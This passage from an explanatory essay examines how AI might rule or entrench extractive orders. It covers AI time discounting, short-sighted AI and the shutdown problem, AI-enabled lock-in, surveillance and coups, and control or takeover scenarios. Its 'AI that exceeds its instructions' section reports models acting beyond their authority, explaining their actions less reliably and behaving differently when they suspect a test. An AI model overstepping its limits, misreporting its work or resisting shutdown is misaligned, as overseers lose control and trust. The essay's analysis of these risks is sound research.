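With other forms of discounting, an AI's plans can change as the time to act approaches. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95, but it also gives every later year half the weight of the current one. When R is 25, sparing people costs it 70 coins this year and the later gains are worth only about 48, so it strips people of their resources now. If it could commit to waiting a year, it would plan to spare them after that, because the 70-coin cost would then also count for only half as much today. Such an AI could sincerely promise to spare people next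 year, then strip them when the time came.

### What tests of current models can show

Nobody can test a dominant AI, but researchers have asked language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose between money now and more money later, with conflicting results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates three to eight times lower than people's.

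The second comparison uses a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward due in D days is worth its amount divided by 1 + kD, where k is the discount rate. For people, k was about 0.013, which makes $100 due in 100 days worth about $43 now. For the models, k was below 0.005, which makes the same reward worth at least $67. The two papers tested different models with different questions, so they don't show that models became more patient between 2024 and 2026.

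*EconEvals* provides the most detailed figures. Sixteen models chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%.

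Most of the models were fairly consistent, and newer ones tended to be more so. In a separate test with six models, adding a name for the user barely changed the results. When the researchers told models which interest rate to use, nearly all applied it accurately.

A dominant AI with any of the 16 models' rates would meet Thompson's original condition, which tolerates rates up to about 36%. When R is 25, the limit falls to about 7%, and an AI with GPT-5's rate would still spare people, but one with Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate would not. These rates are a poor way to predict how either model would rule, because the models were giving financial advice, and rates between 4% and 11% are close to what people pay on loans or hope to earn on investments. A model could have learned to recommend a sensible return without being impatient itself. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates carry over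 to other settings.

Other tests find much less consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose and the delay shrank. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to choose between small sums a few weeks apart. Some gave the same answer whatever role the researchers assigned them, and others answered almost at random. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini became clearly more patient when told to think of the future and less patient when told to think of the present. Both were also more willing to wait when playing a finance minister and less willing when imagining a disaster.

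Those two models behaved patiently when told to act as an AI, but this doesn't clearly support Thompson because they were playing a role. A model can imitate a patient minister or a desperate survivor without having that character's preferences when it acts for itself.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, so that each further month of delay mattered less than the one before. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. The paper infers that larger models put considerable weight on the distant future. If a dominant AI also discounted hyperbolically, Thompson's constant δ would not describe it accurately.

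Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could reason about deadlines. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was presented first. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model that appears to prefer later rewards may therefore have failed to work out which reward can arrive before the deadline.

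Researchers can also change a model's apparent patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to Qwen3-4B's internal calculations, which more than tripled the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one. Stronger changes made its writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to financial advice. If the technique worked on more capable models, developers could choose an AI's time horizon, although probably only while they still controlled it.

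None of these tests gave a model anything of its own to lose. A better test would put models in charge of a simulated economy for many rounds and vary both their chance of losing control and how much they could earn without the people in it. That would test whether the models spare people because they are patient, because people are useful, or for some other reason.

### Is a short-sighted AI safer?

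Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future. According to Thompson, the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley suggest that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Gaining power usually takes time, so it is worth little to an AI that doesn't care what happens after next week. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did hold power would take everything right away.

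These claims are compatible because the first concerns how likely an AI is to gain power and the second concerns what it does afterwards. The overall danger depends on both. Suppose a far-sighted AI has a 10% chance of gaining power and would then destroy half of what people value, while a short-sighted one has a 2% chance and would destroy all of it. The expected loss is 5% for the first and 2% for the second, so the short-sighted AI is safer. If the short-sighted AI's chance were 8% instead, its expected loss would also be 8%, making it the more dangerous of the two. Nobody knows the real figures. A short-sighted AI could also gain power without seeking it, if a government put it in charge of an army or an electricity grid.

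*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Thornley's own proposal as training an agent to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, meaning that it compares possible futures only if they last equally long. This would not really make the agent short-sighted. It would choose a ten-year future in which it collects 50 coins over a ten-year future in which it collects 40. But it has no preference between operating for ten years and operating for one, so it has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to behave this way, and the agents learned to collect coins almost as well as possible without favouring longer or shorter runs.

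Such an agent can still plan ahead within a long future. Suppose it gave equal weight to lasting one year and lasting ten, and controlled people on the terms of Thompson's original example. Taxing them in the first year instead of taking everything would cost it 70 coins if it lasted only that year, but gain it 225 if it lasted ten and took everything at the end, so it would tax them, at least at first. Thompson's warning therefore applies to AIs that care little about later years, but not necessarily to Thornley's.

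The warning also depends on people being useful to the AI. If R is larger than T, a far-sighted AI also strips people of resources, so making the AI short-sighted leaves them no worse off after it takes power and may stop it from taking power at all. And if replacing people takes a lot of resources at first, only a short-sighted AI keeps them.

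## Could AI make an extractive order last indefinitely?

Whoever holds power, human or machine, might use AI to remove the threats that ended earlier regimes. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered a related danger, a totalitarian government that rules the whole world permanently. Totalitarian governments are an extreme kind of dominant actor because they try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives.

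Totalitarian regimes have so far been short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Chinese government let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976. In extracts from a draft he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

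Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession. It needs new leaders who believe in it as much as the old ones did, but future leaders may lose their faith when they see how people live in freer countries. The regime could cut itself off from those countries, but it would then fall dangerously far behind them. He therefore fears any technology that makes succession easier, and any movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rivals.

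North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan. The regime has passed power from father to son twice without collapsing or relaxing much, even though it borders a much richer and freer country. It did fall far behind South Korea, as he would expect, but nuclear weapons and Chinese support have helped protect it.

Writing on Econlib, Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that this was partly guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) also thinks global domination by one totalitarian power is unlikely. He puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a highly simplified calculation. But he adds that AI could solve the succession problem if a regime built its ideology and aims into a lasting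 AI system.

### Storing a goal and carrying it out

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution built from AGI systems, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would be lock-in, in which some feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. They claim only that this is feasible, not likely.

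The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Written records preserve too little of it, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. The institution could instead store an AI that had learned its founders' wishes in detail, and consult it whenever a new question arose.

Copying would protect the stored AI from damage. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year. If the institution keeps eleven copies and corrects them by majority vote every year, the chance of an uncorrected error in a million years is about 0.04%. This assumes errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

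The institution would also need AI systems that reliably pursue the stored goal. Building them is known as the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's companies do. It could manage with AI no more capable than a person, examine each system slowly and at great expense, and ban less reliable competing systems.

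William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and build every military and police robot to obey it. The government would store copies of the original AGI in many places and reload one from time to time to check that the working systems hadn't changed. The constitution could protect free elections or entitle one family to half of everything people earn.

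Finally, the institution would have to stop other people from disrupting it. As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one loyal AI watching each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to a human brain. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to about 6% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues expect much less surveillance to be enough, mainly to stop people from building very destructive weapons or escaping into space.

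### Removing what ended earlier regimes

Many governments have tried to last and failed, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the main causes of failure could disappear. Foreigners have conquered some regimes and unsettled others. Japan's rulers, for example, suppressed nearly all use of guns while the country was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would not face this threat, because there would be no other states.

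Ageing could also stop mattering, either because medicine prevents it or because an AI rules. Caplan considers succession the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if he didn't age. Both could be right if rivals remove most dictators before old age does, and surviving regimes change most when a leader dies.

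MacAskill imagines Stalin making AI copies of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. The copies in the Politburo might have plotted against him more than its real members did. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness, so they expect a newly designed AI to be more stable than a copied ruler.

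New technology has often helped new ideas and groups gain power, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Such shifts in power would end once people had invented everything they could. They might end sooner if one group controlled nearly all the wealth and weapons, because rivals would struggle to overtake it with any single invention.

Rebellions have often succeeded because soldiers or officials joined them or refused to stop them. If obedient machines did the work of soldiers and officials, the regime would no longer depend on people who could change sides.

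### Seizing power without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that obedient machines could also help a small group take power in the first place. Without such machines, plotters need many helpers, who may refuse to cooperate. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

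Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them take part is 12%. If AI replaces all but three, the chance that those three all take part is 73%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey him personally. People at an AI company could secretly make a system loyal to themselves before an army adopts it. Or a few people could have exclusive use of an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems.

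AI soldiers could make coups easier or harder. Human soldiers decide for themselves, so a plotter can usually find some who will help. Thousands of copies of one AI would probably all obey or all refuse, and which they do could depend on how its developers trained it.

### What a million years requires

An order has an even chance of lasting a million years if its yearly hazard h satisfies

e^(−1,000,000h) = 0.5.

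This makes h about 7 in 10 million. Arbesman's empires lasted 220 years on average, so their hazard was about 6,600 times higher. Caplan's thousand years is much easier to reach, because an even chance of lasting that long requires a hazard only about 6.6 times lower than the empires' hazard.

| Share of the empires' hazard removed | Mean life in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
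|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 1% | practically zero |
| 90% | 2,200 | 63% | practically zero |
| 99% | 22,000 | 96% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 220,000 | over 99% | 1% |
| 99.985% | 1.4 million | over 99% | 50% |

An order that solved succession and rebellion could therefore last for millennia and still have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Even natural disasters matter over that long. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity or permanently destroying civilisation this century. At that rate, about one in a million a year, the chance of surviving a million years would be only 37%. They expect an AI institution to do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and machines could run on nuclear power.

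The hazard doesn't have to be so low at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40. Suppose an order begins with the same hazard as Arbesman's empires, and each new stage has half the hazard of the last and lasts twice as long. Its chance of surviving each stage is then about 95.6%. Seventeen stages cover 1.3 million years, and the chance of surviving them all is about 46%.

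In the historical data, older states were no safer than young ones. The calculation assumes that AI would change this and keep doing so.

### Would a ruler want permanence?

A ruler who didn't age would have more to gain from staying in power. Suppose a ruler has a discount rate of 2%, collects ten coins a year, and each year faces a 3% chance of dying and a 2% chance of being overthrown. His position is worth 143 coins to him. Halving the risk of overthrow would raise that to 167, so he would pay up to 24 coins to do it. If he could no longer die, halving the risk would raise the value from 250 to 333, and he would pay up to 83.

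But a self-interested ruler has little reason to plan for a million years. If his only risk is a 0.1% chance each year of losing his position, he can already expect to rule for a thousand years, and his position is worth 476 coins. Removing that risk would raise its value only to 500 coins, so he would give up less than 5% of his income to rule forever.

A ruler who wanted to preserve a religion or an ideology might discount the future much less. Making a regime permanent might also take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that rulers would have to make their governments far more stable just to stay in power for a normal lifetime. The surveillance and loyal machines they used to do this might then let them extend their rule indefinitely.

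### When the goal has to fit new facts

Even if a goal is stored perfectly, its interpretation can change. Suppose a constitution gives one family half of what people earn, and it is still in force centuries later, when machines earn most of the income and some of them may count as people. The family and its subjects could disagree about what the rule now requires.

MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But the reloaded AGI would know nothing about the intervening centuries, and whoever briefed it could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways, letting them discuss the question, and using majority votes to remove random errors.

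Voting doesn't remove errors that the copies share. Suppose a persuasive new argument gives each copy a 60% chance of misreading the goal. Even if the copies judge the argument independently, a majority vote of 11 copies will be wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time.

As a last resort, the institution could avoid new ideas altogether by banning philosophical research and even halting technological progress. The option of stagnating makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. But stagnation would reduce an extractive ruler's income. If output would otherwise have grown by 1% a year, then after a century he would collect only 37% of what he could have had.

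They are more confident about storing goals and defending a dominant institution than about alignment and drift, because they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change. Even so, they give at least a 20% probability that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the danger from alien civilisations.

### Rivals and unforeseen shocks

The case for lock-in is strongest for a single dominant power. If several powers compete, none can safely stop developing new technology, and any of them may lose a war. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance could well pull ahead, because AI might speed up its own development and turn a small lead into a decisive one. He adds that even without a winner, rival powers could each keep what they had indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

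Two governments could also sign a treaty and build AI armies that would refuse to break it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. This might prevent wars, but it could also trap their subjects. The landowners who agreed to return one another's runaway workers kept that bargain only if they were patient enough. If AI border guards enforced the same bargain between governments, even impatient rulers would keep it, and nobody could escape to a milder ruler.

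Unforeseen shocks are harder to guard against because nobody can list them. Copies in a thousand places protect an institution against local accidents, but not against a flaw in the software they all run. Cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt about suppressing armed threats, since a centralised world may be vulnerable to attacks that a divided one would survive. If an attacker had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of finding and using a fatal flaw, the order would last 100,000 years on average but have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a million years.

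### AI that exceeds its instructions

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, and it explained what it had done less reliably than its predecessor.

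Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its authority and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

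Both faults would worry a ruler who depended on AI. An AI guard that exceeds its orders could start a war he doesn't want, and one that misreports its actions could hide a plot. He would also struggle to find people to check the AI if most of the population opposed him, so a coup led by a human could end with the AI in control.

Later reports leave open how quickly developers can fix these problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a newer model, GPT-6.2, and describes tests of whether models evade restrictions or mislead users. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model in every situation and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. California sued the company the same week, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety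 agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

Testing could hardly establish the reliability that a million-year order needs. If a system runs for n years without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 7 in 10 million would therefore take about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure. A million copies of the system running at once could complete that in a little over four years, but the test would cover only the conditions that arose in those four years.

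Finnveden and colleagues never claimed that AI was already reliable enough, so these failures don't refute them. OpenAI was competing to release new models, while an institution without rivals could test one for a century. Finnveden and colleagues also think a failure of alignment would more probably leave misaligned AI in charge than return the world to ordinary human government, so it wouldn't necessarily free anyone.

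### Would a permanent ruler take less?

By Olson's reasoning, a ruler who expected to rule forever would extract at the rate that maximises long-run revenue. But fear of revolt may already have kept him below that rate, and AI could remove that fear.

Return to the earlier tax example, in which revenue peaks at a rate of 50% once people have adjusted. Suppose the ruler has a ρ of 2% and faces a 2% yearly chance of foreign conquest. Taxation also creates a yearly risk of revolt equal to 0.32 × t², where t is the tax rate, so a 25% tax adds two percentage points. He chooses the rate that makes his position worth the most:

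| Threats he faces | Tax rate he chooses | His yearly income | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest and revolt | 25% | 19 | 56 |
| Revolt only | about 20% | 16 | 64 |
| Conquest only | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Neither | 50% | 25 | 25 |

As with the palace guard, the ruler takes less when he no longer fears conquest but twice as much when he no longer fears revolt. An AI-enforced order would remove both threats, so its ruler would take 50%.

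Even that limit depends on people being able to work less, hide their income or leave. Caplan points out in his lecture notes that dictators often try to stop people and capital from leaving, and gives the Berlin Wall as an example. If AI surveillance kept people from ever adjusting to higher taxes, the ruler could charge 80% permanently, collecting 53 coins a year and leaving them 13.

A ruler might also design subjects who don't object. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks a dictator's population would probably support him sincerely. Such a ruler wouldn't need secret police, but he would also lose one of the main reasons to limit what he took.

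Cruelty might continue even when it served no purpose. *The totalitarian threat* estimates that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who could do this by other means might give up that brutality. But MacAskill worries that the people most likely to become global dictators are also unusually likely to be sadistic, and such a ruler would have nobody to restrain him.

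AGI could also make society so rich that a ruler could let everyone live comfortably at little cost to himself. He might do so out of kindness, but if machines did all the work, his revenue wouldn't depend on it.

The same technology could make a ruler's promises believable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways its founders approved, such as by democratic vote. A ruler would accept an AI-enforced rule against confiscation because it would reassure the owners who had stopped planting vineyards. He would have no selfish reason to accept a maximum tax below 50%, so other people would have to impose it while they still had the power.
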